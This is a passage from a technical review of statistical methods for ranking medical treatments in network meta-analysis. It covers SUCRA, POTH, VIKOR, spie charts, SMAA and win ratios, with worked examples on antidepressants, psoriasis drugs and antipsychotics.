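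The Bradley–Terry model, first developed for paired comparisons, then turns these wins and ties into an "ability" for each treatment. If there are only ties, as in 21 of 174 published networks, it gives no ranking. This is a useful safeguard, because the other metrics always produce a ranking, even when the evidence is very weak.

The ranking method can also change which treatment comes first. In 179 trials of 18 antidepressants, vortioxetine had the largest estimated effect but the least precise estimates. It ranked first by both P-score and probability of being best. With a threshold of 1.20, only 32% of the 153 comparisons had a winner, and escitalopram ranked first. At higher thresholds, vortioxetine ranked first again.

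Evrenoglou and colleagues assume independence of irrelevant alternatives for the model's probabilities, but this does not guarantee a stable ranking. Because every pair contributes one result, sorting by ability gives the same order as awarding one point for a win and half a point for a tie, much like Copeland's rule (own derivation). Suppose X and Y tie. If a new treatment loses to X but ties with Y, X moves ahead of Y, 1½ points to 1.

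### How certain is the ranking?

The same ranking can come from strong or weak evidence. Wigle, Béliveau and colleagues (2024), in *Precision of Treatment Hierarchy*, compare two sets of SUCRA scores that rank four treatments in the same order: 0.411, 0.472, 0.530 and 0.586 in the first set, and 0.005, 0.334, 0.667 and 0.994 in the second. Only the second set comes from treatments whose effects clearly differ.

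Their measure, POTH, compares the variance of the scores with the largest variance possible for K treatments:

POTH = variance of SUCRA × 12(K − 1) / (K + 1)

POTH is 0 when every treatment scores 0.5 and 1 when every draw gives the same ranking. For the two sets above, it is 0.03 and 0.98 (own calculations). If each draw is treated as a voter, POTH equals Kendall's W, the measure of agreement between rankings used earlier for voting rules and benchmarks (own derivation).

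The median POTH across 267 published networks was 0.67. POTH is 0.70 for early response in the antidepressant data, based on Rücker and Schwarzer's P-scores, and 0.61 for adverse events, based on the example's SUCRA scores (own calculations). The rankings in the example are therefore about as certain as those in a typical network.

POTH can be high even when first place is uncertain, if the weakest treatments are easy to tell apart from the rest. Wigle and colleagues therefore also calculate it for subsets, such as the top two or three treatments. *Answering complex hierarchy questions in network meta-analysis* (Papakonstantinou, Salanti and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates the probability of each complete ranking. In the example with drugs A, B and C, the most probable ranking is CAB, at 40%, but A ranks above C in 60% of draws.

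These measures cover only statistical uncertainty. They do not detect bias in the trials, so a precise ranking can still be wrong.

### Should uncertainty count against a treatment?

In *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025) reject the view that every metric is valid for its own question. They ask which question decision-makers should answer. Under standard decision theory, decision-makers should choose the treatment with the highest *expected value*, the average of its plausible effects, regardless of how uncertain those effects are. In practice, guideline panels often recommend several treatments and prefer those with more certain effects.

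Ades and colleagues propose *loss-adjusted expected value* for panels that want to avoid risk. If v is a treatment's advantage over the standard treatment, its adjusted value is

expected value of v − expected value of max(0, −v)

The second term is the average loss from choosing a treatment that may be worse than the standard one. The adjustment halves an expected advantage of 1 when the standard deviation is 2.3 and removes all of it when the standard deviation is 3.6. The panel then recommends the best treatment and any others close enough to it, after a similar adjustment for uncertainty.

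A ranking passes their test if it puts the treatment with the higher expected value first when two are equally uncertain, and the more certain treatment first when two have the same expected value. They tried several metrics on 25 hypothetical treatments, and both SUCRA and the probability of being best failed. Expected value also failed, but only because the test counts uncertainty against a treatment, and whether it should is the point in dispute.

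A stronger criticism is that a method from the GRADE Working Group, which develops guidance for guideline panels, can stop recommending one treatment when another is added, even if the added treatment isn't recommended. The method first selects treatments that are very likely to beat the standard one by an important amount, then promotes any that are very likely to beat another selected treatment by that amount. Suppose A and B pass the first step, but B's effect is too uncertain for A to beat it convincingly. The panel recommends both. If a third treatment, C, also passes the first step and A clearly beats it, only A is promoted, and the panel no longer recommends B.

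In ten network meta-analyses from NICE, which produces clinical guidelines in the UK, expected value recommended a median of five treatments and the loss-adjusted version three. GRADE's method left out the treatment with the highest expected value in three of the ten. SUCRA failed the test, but when Ades and colleagues took as many of its top treatments as expected value recommended, the two lists matched in all ten analyses.

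Ades and colleagues argue that avoiding risk suits a patient who makes a decision only once, whereas risks average out for an agency that makes many decisions. This argument is weak when the outcome is whether a patient responds. Suppose 50% of patients respond to one drug, and the response rate for another is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. A single patient has a 50% chance of responding to either drug, so the uncertainty makes no difference to that patient. A panel choosing for 1,000 patients can expect about 500 responses with the first drug, but about 400 or 600 with the second. The panel therefore has more reason than the patient to prefer the drug with the known response rate.

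## How are treatments ranked across benefits and harms?

A network meta-analysis with five outcomes gives each treatment five scores, and a panel then has to weigh them against one another. Statisticians have published several methods for doing this with a diagram or a formula. Each method builds in a trade-off between benefit and harm, and four questions help to find it:

- Can a dominated treatment come out ahead of one that dominates it?
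- Can the presence of a third treatment change the order of two others?
- Can a large enough benefit make up for any harm?
- Who or what sets the weights?

### Partial orders and Hasse diagrams

The most cautious method ranks one treatment above another only if it scores better on every outcome, which is nearly the same as dominance. Mathematicians call the result a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked. In 2017 Rücker and Schwarzer proposed drawing it as a *Hasse diagram*, with a line from each treatment down to those it dominates, except where other lines already imply the ranking. If A dominates B and B dominates C, the diagram has no direct line from A to C.

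The R help page *Partial order of treatments in network meta-analysis* gives P-scores for seven treatments of nasopharyngeal cancer on four outcomes. Only 8 of the 21 pairs can be ordered (own calculation). Radiotherapy with chemotherapy both before and after it cannot be ordered against any other treatment, because it has the highest score for controlling the tumour locally (0.90) and the lowest for controlling its spread (0.10).

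The diagram for the eight antidepressant classes has two levels. Hypericum and low-dose SARI are at the top, and nine lines run from them to the six dominated classes.

A partial order ranks one treatment above another only if it is at least as good on every outcome, so it needs no weights and no benefit can make up for a harm. A third treatment can affect how two others are ranked only if it changes their scores, as it can with SUCRA and P-scores. A panel can avoid this by comparing the estimated effects instead of the scores.

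### P-scores for several outcomes

A treatment's P-score on one outcome is the average certainty that it is better than each competitor. Mavridis, Porcher and colleagues (2019), in *Extensions of the probabilistic ranking metrics of competing treatments in network meta‐analysis*, extend this to several outcomes by requiring the treatment to be better on all of them at once. For K treatments, the score of x is

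P(x) = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ P(x is better than y on every outcome), summed over all competitors y

The calculation needs the correlations between outcomes, which trials rarely report. Mavridis and colleagues assumed values of 0.5 and −0.5 to illustrate the method on 212 trials of 15 antipsychotics and placebo. The table shows some of their results as percentages. Higher is always better, so a drug with a high score for weight gain causes little weight gain.

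| Treatment | Symptoms | Staying on treatment | Weight gain | First two together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amisulpride | 92 | 93 | 69 | 87 | 56 |
| Risperidone | 79 | 73 | 44 | 70 | 26 |
| Clozapine | 99 | 85 | 17 | 85 | 14 |
| Haloperidol | 53 | 15 | 86 | 13 | 5 |
| Olanzapine | 85 | 89 | 5 | 81 | 3 |
| Placebo | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

Clozapine is the most effective drug, but its score falls from 85% to 14% when weight gain is included. A treatment that is certain to be worst on one outcome scores zero, no matter how small the difference is or how good its other results are. The score does not account for how much each outcome matters, so mild weight gain can lower a drug's score as much as a dangerous side effect can.

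A panel can make this less strict by setting a tolerance. In a comparison on symptoms and weight alone, Mavridis and colleagues gradually increased the extra weight gain they would accept. Clozapine overtook amisulpride only when the tolerance reached 0.65 standard deviations, a large difference. When a drug also had to be better on symptoms by at least 0.2 standard deviations, clozapine overtook amisulpride at a tolerance of 0.4.

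The score also depends on which treatments are compared. If the effects were known exactly, a treatment's score would be the share of competitors it dominates. In the antidepressant example, Hypericum would then score 5/7 and low-dose SARI 4/7. Without placebo they would tie, and without rMAO-A as well, low-dose SARI would lead by 4/5 to 3/5 (own calculations). When some effects are estimated much less precisely than others, a treatment can score higher than one with better estimates on every outcome, as can also happen with ordinary P-scores.

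### The area of a spie chart

Daly, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2020), in *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety*, draw a pie chart for each treatment, with one slice per outcome. The angle of a slice shows the outcome's weight, and its radius shows the treatment's score, usually its SUCRA. The shaded area, as a share of the full circle, is

A = Σ wᵢ yᵢ²

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and yᵢ is the score on outcome i. This improves on the radar plot, which joins the scores into a polygon whose area depends on the order of the outcomes around the circle. In an analysis of 13 dietary oils and fats and four blood lipids, safflower oil came fourth with one order and sixth with another.

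The area of a spie chart never ranks a dominated treatment ahead, because a better score always enlarges a slice. But the area depends on squared scores, which favours treatments with uneven scores. With equal weights, it equals the square of the average score plus the variance of the scores, so a treatment that scores 1 and 0 beats one that scores 0.7 on both outcomes. Safflower oil is best for total and LDL cholesterol but last for HDL cholesterol. With equal weights, it has the largest area, just ahead of rapeseed oil, although its average SUCRA is the fourth highest (own calculations). Spie charts therefore allow a benefit to make up for a harm more readily than an average does.

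For the lipids, Daly and colleagues took weights from a model that predicts heart disease in women aged 50 to 64. They gave total cholesterol a weight of 40%, LDL 35%, HDL 17% and triglycerides 8%. A risk model is a better source of weights than guesswork, but this model's coefficients apply to changes in lipid levels, which SUCRA does not measure.

They also suggest weighting each outcome by the sum of its squared correlations with every outcome, including itself. This is meant to avoid counting related outcomes twice, but it gives them more weight than equal weighting does. If two outcomes are identical and a third is unrelated to them, the sums are 2, 2 and 1, so the identical pair gets 80% of the weight, compared with 67% under equal weights (own calculation).

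Daly and colleagues' second example, a comparison of psoriasis treatments, shows the danger of putting benefits and harms in one chart. Ixekizumab scores 0.99, 0.70 and 0.96 on three measures of benefit but only 0.14 on withdrawal due to adverse events. With equal weights, its area on the chart is still the second largest of the eight treatments. Daly and colleagues therefore recommend making separate charts for benefits and harms and plotting the two areas against each other. They also question whether to combine the harms at all, since good results on several could hide a bad result on another.

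### Subtracting harm from benefit

Separate charts leave the reader to decide how much harm a benefit is worth. Chiocchia, Furukawa and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and visualising the trade-off between benefits and harms*, make that decision explicit by combining the two areas:

net benefit = A(benefit) − λ × A(harm)

In the harm chart, a larger area means more harm. The number λ runs from 0, which ignores harm, to 1.

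An analysis of 18 antidepressants used estimated probabilities instead of SUCRA scores. After consultation with clinicians, the analysis gave remission 70% of the benefit weight and response 30%. Dropout due to side effects had 70% of the harm weight, and dropout for any reason had 30%. Vortioxetine, bupropion and escitalopram were the best options at every value of λ, and reboxetine was the worst.

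This stability offers limited reassurance, because squaring makes small probabilities very small. The harm areas range from 0.01 to 0.05 and the benefit areas from 0.14 to 0.27, so harm has little influence even when λ is 1. With λ at 1, raising remission from 40% to 41% offsets an increase in dropout due to side effects from 10% to almost 14% (own calculations). Nobody chose this trade-off, and it changes with the starting percentages.

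In an analysis of antipsychotics, harm had more effect. Haloperidol fell from among the best drugs to the worst active one as λ increased.

With SUCRA scores, a third treatment can change the order of two others even if its trials do not change the estimates for those two. Probabilities avoid this problem, which is one reason to prefer them, as Chiocchia and colleagues do. They do not regard net benefit as a ranking metric, because few people could say how much "area" of harm they would accept, but they recommend it for checking whether a treatment still does well as λ changes.

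### Leaving the weights open

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, or SMAA, uses the additive value model without requiring exact weights. A computer draws weights and treatment effects at random, ranks the treatments and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which a treatment comes first is its *first-rank acceptability*. If a panel can only order the outcomes by importance, it can restrict the draws to weights that follow that order.

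Tervonen, Naci and colleagues (2015), in *Applying multiple criteria decision analysis to comparative benefit-risk assessment*, used SMAA to compare six statins for people without cardiovascular disease. Much of their work went into preparing the criteria. They did not use stopping treatment because of adverse events as a criterion, since most such cases were probably due to muscle pain or raised liver enzymes, which were already criteria. For strokes and heart attacks, they counted only non-fatal cases, because death from any cause was a separate criterion.

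They then converted relative effects into absolute risks. A relative risk of 1.5 looks more important than one of 0.8, but if the starting risks are 2% and 50% respectively, the first adds one case per hundred patients and the second prevents ten. The clinical expert who acted as decision-maker was likely to prefer fluvastatin, and adding more information about the expert's preferences did not change this.

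A simplified version for the antidepressant example treats the SUCRA scores as exact and every set of weights as equally likely. Low-dose SARI ranks first in 72% of draws of the weights, Hypericum in 28%, and the dominated classes in none (own calculations).

The 72% is a share of possible weights, not the probability that low-dose SARI is the better drug. Drawing the weights at random does not make the analysis neutral, because the share also depends on which outcomes are included. Removing loss to follow-up due to adverse events raises it to 94%, while removing loss to follow-up for any reason instead lowers it to 57% (own calculations).

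*Efficacy and safety of neoadjuvant chemotherapy regimens for triple-negative breast cancer* shows the same sensitivity without using preference data. It compared regimens on complete response and serious side effects in four analyses. The harm was anaemia in one, neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells) in another, thrombocytopenia (a shortage of platelets) in a third, and all three in the fourth. Three regimens came first in at least one analysis. When all three harms were included, the leading regimen came first in only 34% of draws.

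First-rank acceptability has the same weakness as the probability of being best, because similar treatments split the first places. If the antidepressant list contained three nearly identical versions of low-dose SARI, each could come first in about 24% of draws, which would put Hypericum in the lead with 28% (own calculation).

### VIKOR

Evrenoglou and colleagues, whose scores supply the antidepressant example, adapted a method called VIKOR from manufacturing and supply-chain management. It measures how far each treatment falls short of an ideal one with a SUCRA of 1 on every outcome. For treatment k, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the overall shortfall is

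S(k) = Σ wᵢ × (1 − SUCRA of k on outcome i)

and the worst shortfall is

R(k) = the largest value of wᵢ × (1 − SUCRA of k on outcome i)

With equal weights, S is simply 1 minus the average SUCRA. R depends only on the treatment's weakest outcome. VIKOR rescales both so that the best treatment in the list gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then mixes them:

Q(k) = v × [S(k) − S(min)] / [S(max) − S(min)] + (1 − v) × [R(k) − R(min)] / [R(max) − R(min)]

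Lower values of Q are better. The panel chooses v, usually ½, to decide how much the overall shortfall counts relative to the worst one.

The treatment with the lowest Q is the only winner if it meets two conditions:

1. *Acceptable advantage*: its Q is lower than the runner-up's by at least 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of treatments. This is the gap there would be if the values were evenly spaced from 0 to 1.
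2. *Acceptable stability*: it also ranks first on both S and R.

If only the second condition fails, the top two treatments form a *compromise set*. If the first fails, the set contains every treatment whose Q is less than 1/(K − 1) above the lowest Q.

### Physical therapies and antidepressants

Evrenoglou and colleagues applied VIKOR to 54 studies of eleven physical therapies for knee osteoarthritis, including placebo and no treatment. They weighted the two outcomes, pain and disability, equally and set v to ½. The table shows the four highest-ranked treatments and the lowest-ranked one.

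| Treatment | SUCRA, pain | SUCRA, disability | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerobic exercise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Proprioception exercise | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Aquatic exercise | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Strength exercise | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Placebo | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Aerobic exercise ranks first but fails the first condition, because its lead over the second-ranked treatment is less than the required 1/10. It therefore shares the compromise set with aquatic exercise and proprioception exercise, which trains the sense of joint position. The term "compromise set" is misleading here, since aerobic exercise has the best score on both outcomes and choosing it requires no compromise. VIKOR never ranks a dominated treatment above the one that dominates it, but it can put both in the compromise set.

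A shared set is reasonable when the evidence is so uncertain that the 95% credible interval for aerobic exercise's rank on pain runs from first to eighth. But the required gap depends on the number of treatments, not on the uncertainty, so more trials would not reduce it. The set also depends on the statistical model. In the model that shares information between outcomes, aquatic exercise has a Q of 0.13, which is too high to be included.

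The next table shows the results for the antidepressant classes, again with equal weights and without NRI. The last column gives the multi-outcome P-scores, first without and then with correlations between outcomes.

| Class | S | R | Q | Multi-outcome P-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose SARI | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Hypericum | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.37, 0.41 |
| rMAO-A | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.01, 0.02 |
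| SSRI | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| SNRI | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Placebo | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| TCA | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| NaSSa | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Low-dose SARI ranks first on S, R and Q, but its lead of 0.01 over Hypericum is far below the required 1/7, so the two make up the compromise set. The model that shares information can also estimate NRI's missing effect on adverse events. Under this model, the compromise set is the same and NRI ranks last of the nine classes.

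VIKOR and Kemeny's rule rank low-dose SARI first, the multi-outcome P-score ranks Hypericum first, and Borda's rule ranks the two equally. The P-score's result may differ because of its inputs rather than its formula. Evrenoglou and colleagues calculated it from separate analyses of each outcome, and VIKOR also ranks Hypericum first when it uses the scores from those analyses (own calculation).

Being better on five outcomes at once is a demanding test. If two treatments were equally good and the five results independent, each would pass only 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time. By that standard, Hypericum's score of 0.37 to 0.41 is high, although Evrenoglou and colleagues consider it rather low for a treatment in first place.

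The ranking also depends on the form of the scores. Evrenoglou and colleagues also ran a "fuzzy" version of VIKOR, which replaces SUCRA with each treatment's median rank and the limits of its credible interval. With the same standard model, Hypericum ranks first in this version, by 0.02 to 0.04.

### Does VIKOR protect against harm?

Evrenoglou and colleagues also re-analysed the psoriasis data. Under VIKOR, secukinumab was the only winner and ixekizumab ranked fourth, down from second in the spie chart analysis. They attribute the drop to VIKOR's R score, which reflects ixekizumab's poor result on withdrawals.

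The weights explain the difference just as well. Three of the four outcomes measure benefit, so equal weights give harm only a quarter of the total. If withdrawals get half the weight and the three benefits together get the other half, the spie chart ranks all eight treatments in the same order as VIKOR (own calculation).

R gives only limited protection against serious harms. It compares weighted shortfalls, so a serious harm with a small weight may never be a treatment's largest shortfall. It also uses SUCRA, which measures how a treatment compares with others but not how many patients it harms. And because R is only part of Q, a good overall score can still offset the worst harm in the list.

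### How the list of treatments changes VIKOR's result

VIKOR applies min-max scaling to S and R, so removing a treatment can change how much each counts. Suppose a panel drops etanercept, methotrexate and placebo from the psoriasis data, all of which secukinumab dominates. The table uses the same SUCRA scores before and after the removal to isolate the effect of the scaling (own calculations).

| Treatment | S | R | Q with all eight | Q with these five |
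|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secukinumab | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ustekinumab | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Adalimumab | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Ixekizumab | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Infliximab | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

Adalimumab and ixekizumab swap places in the ranking. The three dropped treatments had the largest overall shortfalls (S), so without them the range of S shrinks from 0.71 to 0.26, while the range of R hardly changes. Each point of overall shortfall now counts almost three times as much, which helps ixekizumab.

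The compromise set is just as sensitive. If a panel reruns VIKOR on only the three exercises in the physical therapy set, aquatic exercise drops out. If it then reruns VIKOR on the remaining two, aerobic exercise is the only winner (own calculations, with fixed SUCRA scores). When only two treatments are compared, their Q values don't depend on how much they differ on S and R. A treatment that is better on both measures gets a Q of 0 and the other gets a Q of 1. If each is better on one measure and v is ½, they tie.

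The scaling problem could be solved by fixing the range of S at 0 to 1 and the range of R at 0 to the largest weight. Adalimumab would then stay ahead of ixekizumab, with a Q of 0.49 against 0.58, whichever other treatments were in the list, if the SUCRA scores stayed the same (own calculation). But SUCRA scores also depend on the list, so a panel would need to replace them with absolute risks on fixed scales.

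The table compares the methods on the four questions. It judges dominance by the scores or estimates that each method uses.

| Method | Can a dominated treatment come out ahead? | Can a third treatment change the order? | Can a benefit make up for any harm? | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasse diagram | No | Only by changing the scores | No | None needed |
| Multi-outcome P-score | Yes, if precision differs | Yes | Only within a set tolerance | None, apart from tolerances |
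| Spie chart | No | Only by changing the scores | Yes | The panel or a risk model |
| Benefit area minus harm area | No | Not if it uses absolute probabilities | Yes, unless λ is large | Clinicians, with λ varied |
| SMAA | Not if the effects are exact | Yes | Yes, under some weights | Random draws, with or without limits |
| VIKOR | No | Yes | Yes, but the worst result counts extra | The panel (equal in the examples) |

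### What guideline panels and regulators do

Guideline panels often sort outcomes by importance without giving them numerical weights. Daly and colleagues report that the psoriasis guideline group called two measures of benefit "critical", and the third measure and withdrawal due to adverse events "important". A panel cannot tell from these labels how many extra withdrawals to accept in exchange for clearer skin. Under the GRADE procedure, the panel makes that judgement itself for each pair of treatments.

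Some guidelines have not compared individual drugs. Tervonen and colleagues noted in 2015 that guidelines had ignored important differences between the six statins.

Regulators usually face the narrower question of whether one drug's benefits outweigh its risks. For example, European regulators approved the weight-loss drug rimonabant in 2006, and it left the market in January 2009 because of serious psychiatric side effects, including suicide. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* (E, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by then nobody had done a formal quantitative analysis that combined the drug's benefits, its risks and their relative importance, and that drug companies make limited use of such methods.

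E and colleagues work at Sanofi, the company that developed rimonabant. They tested eight methods on the drug as part of PROTECT, a European research project, and did not intend to comment on the regulators' decision. Two methods only organise the evidence, for example in a table of effects, and leave readers to weigh it. Four compare one benefit with one risk at a time, or describe single effects, such as the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit. Only the additive value model and SMAA combine all the criteria with weights. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* reports that the project also tried SMAA on the antibiotic telithromycin and the blood thinner warfarin.

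The additive model's result depended on whose weights it used. With weights from the project's physicians and regulators, small changes to the weights could switch the preferred option between rimonabant and placebo. With weights from its statisticians, who stood in for laypeople, rimonabant ranked above placebo even after moderate changes. The weights came from a few team members rather than patients, so the results cannot show whether withdrawing the drug was right.

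Another problem is that E and colleagues derived their weights from average ratings of importance, from 0 to 10. Importance alone does not determine how much of one criterion is worth giving up for a gain in another.

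## Should outcomes be combined within each patient first?

The methods in the previous section average each outcome over all the patients in a group and then combine the averages. Researchers can instead combine each patient's outcomes first and then compare the groups. This takes into account whether the patients who benefit are also the ones harmed, which the averages do not show.

Suppose that drugs X and Y each help 50 patients out of 100 and each cause a side effect in 50. Their averages are identical, but their patients fare differently:

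| Result | Patients on X | Patients on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit only | 0 | 50 |
| Benefit and side effect | 50 | 0 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |
| Side effect only | 0 | 50 |

Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025), in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, use the same numbers to criticise separate analyses of each outcome. If the benefit and the side effect are equally important, they consider X worthless, because the side effect cancels every benefit. They consider Y a good treatment if doctors can find the right patients for it. That condition matters because giving Y to everyone makes as many patients worse off as better off.

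If a patient's overall result is the sum of a value for each outcome, it makes no difference whether we combine outcomes within each patient first or average each outcome across patients first, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. If the benefit counts as +1 and the side effect as −1, both drugs average 0. The order matters when the outcomes interact, for example if fatigue keeps a patient from enjoying a remission. It also matters when patients can stop treatment, because those who get only the side effect from Y can stop taking it and lose nothing, but those who get the side effect from X would have to give up the benefit too.

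The published antidepressant data report each outcome separately, so they can't show whether low-dose SARI is more like X or Y. Evrenoglou and colleagues estimated correlations between treatment effects, not between outcomes in the same patient.

### Adding up each patient's ranks

In 1984 Peter O'Brien proposed a rank-sum test for trials with several outcomes. It ranks all the patients on each outcome, adds up each patient's ranks, and compares the average sum in the two groups. This is Borda's rule with patients as the alternatives and outcomes as the criteria. According to *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints*, O'Brien wanted his tests to perform well when a treatment improves the outcomes consistently. That aim does not cover a treatment that improves some outcomes and worsens others.

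O'Brien's test adds up ranks within each patient, but the difference it finds between the groups is the same as if it had first averaged the ranks for each outcome within each group (own derivation). Which outcomes occur together in a patient affects only how much the sums vary, and so how certain the difference is. The test therefore gives X and Y the same average.

Like Borda counts, average ranks can also reverse the order of two groups when other groups are added. *When is population mean rank a thing?* (2023) simulates a single outcome in groups of 100. With only groups A and B, A has the higher average rank, 113 against 88. After two more groups are added, B has the higher average rank, 210 against 190, although no result in A or B has changed.

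### Comparing patients in pairs

The Finkelstein–Schoenfeld test of 1999 and the win ratio, introduced in 2012, compare patients two at a time. As Oakes describes in *On the Intransitivity of the Win Ratio*, the procedure compares a treated patient with a control patient on the main outcome, such as time to death, and uses a secondary outcome if that doesn't show which patient did better. This is a lexicographic rule within each pair.

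The win ratio then divides the treated patients' wins by their losses. The Finkelstein–Schoenfeld test scores each patient by wins minus losses against everyone else in the trial, then compares the two groups' scores. This scoring resembles Borda's rule, so the test is lexicographic across outcomes and Borda-like across patients.

The lexicographic step can hide serious harm. Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, imagine a trial in which every control patient dies slightly earlier than every treated patient, but all the treated patients and none of the controls have a severe non-fatal event. The treatment wins every comparison, because no number of lower-ranked events can make up for a higher-ranked one (*Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial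 endpoints*).

Yet a low-ranked outcome can decide the result if most pairs of patients tie on every outcome above it. *Comparing different methods for analysing hierarchical composite* re-analysed BALANCE, a trial of 7 against 14 days of antibiotics. No analysis of the main set of outcomes found evidence of a difference, but when length of hospital stay was added as a tie-breaker, 7 of 11 analyses favoured the shorter course. Researchers may also not agree on an order. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) notes that a trial team may put death first but leave two non-fatal outcomes unordered.

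Comparing X patients directly with Y patients can't separate the two drugs, whichever outcome is ranked first. A Y patient with only the benefit beats every X patient, and one with only the side effect loses to every X patient, so Y wins half the time. The drugs differ when compared with placebo patients who have neither the benefit nor the side effect. If the benefit is ranked first, X wins half its comparisons and ties the rest, while Y wins half and loses half. If the side effect is ranked first, X loses half and ties the rest, and Y's results stay the same (own calculations).

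These comparisons are also difficult to use when advising a patient. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) describes the ideal measure as the probability that a given person does better with the treatment than without it. A trial usually can't observe this, because each patient is either treated or untreated. Thomsen and colleagues show that comparing different patients instead can mislead. Suppose three patients would score 1, 3 and 5 with treatment and 6, 2 and 4 without it. Two of the three do better with treatment, but comparing every treated score with every untreated score gives the treatment three wins and six losses.

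### Ranking whole results

*Desirability of outcome ranking* (DOOR) first sorts patients into a few categories, from the most to the least desirable overall result. Hamasaki and colleagues illustrate it with a trial of two antibiotics for complicated urinary infections. The non-fatal events were treatment failure, infectious complications and serious adverse events.

| Overall result | Doripenem | Levofloxacin |
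|---|---|---|
| Alive, no events | 263 | 253 |
| Alive, one event | 93 | 111 |
| Alive, two events | 16 | 9 |
| Alive, three events | 1 | 1 |
| Dead | 1 | 0 |

Death comes before everything else, as in a lexicographic rule, but the three non-fatal events count equally. The analysis then compares every patient on one drug with every patient on the other:

DOOR probability = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

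Doripenem has 32,769 wins, 30,100 losses and 77,007 ties, which gives a DOOR probability of 51%. The win ratio for the same comparisons, which ignores the 55% of pairs that tie, is 1.09 (own calculations). The 95% confidence interval for the DOOR probability runs from 47.6% to 54.3%, so neither treatment is clearly better overall. When the outcomes were analysed separately, doripenem was significantly better on treatment failure and significantly worse on infectious complications.

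The DOOR probability uses only the order of the categories. *Partial credit* gives each category a grade from 0 to 100 and compares the average grades. It is an additive score, but it applies to each patient's whole result, so it can distinguish X from Y. Suppose benefit alone gets 100, the side effect alone gets 0, and both "benefit and side effect" and "neither" get 70. X then averages 70 and Y averages 50. If the middle grade is 30 instead, Y leads by 50 to 30 (own calculations).

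### Win probabilities can cycle

Suppose the patients on three treatments have these scores, each equally likely, with higher scores better:

| Treatment | Scores |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

A patient on A has a better score than a patient on B in five of the nine possible pairs. The same is true of B against C, and of C against A. Thomsen and colleagues, who give this example, report a win ratio of 1.25 for each comparison. More patients would not remove the cycle, because it comes from the scores themselves and not from chance.

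They also read the numbers as the results three patients would have on each treatment. The first patient would score 2 on A, 1 on B and 3 on C, which gives the ranking CAB. The other two rank the treatments BCA and ABC. These rankings form the same Condorcet cycle as before, with patients instead of criteria as the voters.

Comparing each treatment with the pool of all patients removes the cycle, as *Success-Odds* (2020) shows for a similar set of dice. Here it gives a three-way tie, as Borda's rule does for Condorcet's cycle. The average scores also tie, at 5. If the 9 were 90, A would have by far the highest average, but the win probabilities would not change.

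### Which tests are always transitive?

A test that compares one number from each group, such as the mean or median, can't cycle because numbers can always be put in order. In 2016 Thomas Lumley and Daniel Gillen proved the converse, that under some technical conditions a two-sample test that never cycles, whatever the distributions, must amount to comparing a single number calculated separately for each group.

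Lumley, in *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test*, outlines the proof. A transitive test puts all possible distributions in order, with some level with each other. Each level can then get a number, and the test compares these numbers. *A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* (2015) gives conditions under which this last step works:

- The ordering covers every pair of distributions and is continuous.
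- Any distribution can be changed gradually into any other.
- A countable list of distributions reaches both ends of the ordering.

Conditions are necessary because a test that never cycles may still produce an order that no single real-valued score can reproduce. One example is a lexicographic test that compares lower quartiles and uses upper quartiles only to break ties.

The theorem applies to tests that must work for all distributions. Win probabilities are also transitive if the treatments are *stochastically ordered*, meaning that for any two of them, one gives patients at least as good a chance as the other of exceeding any given score. This holds if a treatment that helps some patients harms none. Lumley argues that when each treatment is better for some patients and worse for others, nobody can weigh the gains against the losses without knowing their size.

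### Do these cycles occur in trials?

Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, looked for cycles in time to death in three trials. They found none in two trials. In the third, with 25,871 participants, they report that arm A beat C, C beat D and D beat A. All the win ratios were below 1.04, so even a real cycle would involve differences too small to matter to most patients.

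The cycle may also be a labelling error (own calculation). If few patients die, the win ratio is close to the ratio of deaths in the two arms, so win ratios roughly multiply along a chain of comparisons. D beats A with a win ratio of 1.0230 and A beats C with 1.0111, so D should beat C with about 1.0344. The paper gives 1.0346 but lists C as the winner. It also has B beating D with 1.0238, while the other figures imply that D beats B with about 1.0235. Reversing these two results removes the cycle and ranks the arms D, A, B, C from best to worst.

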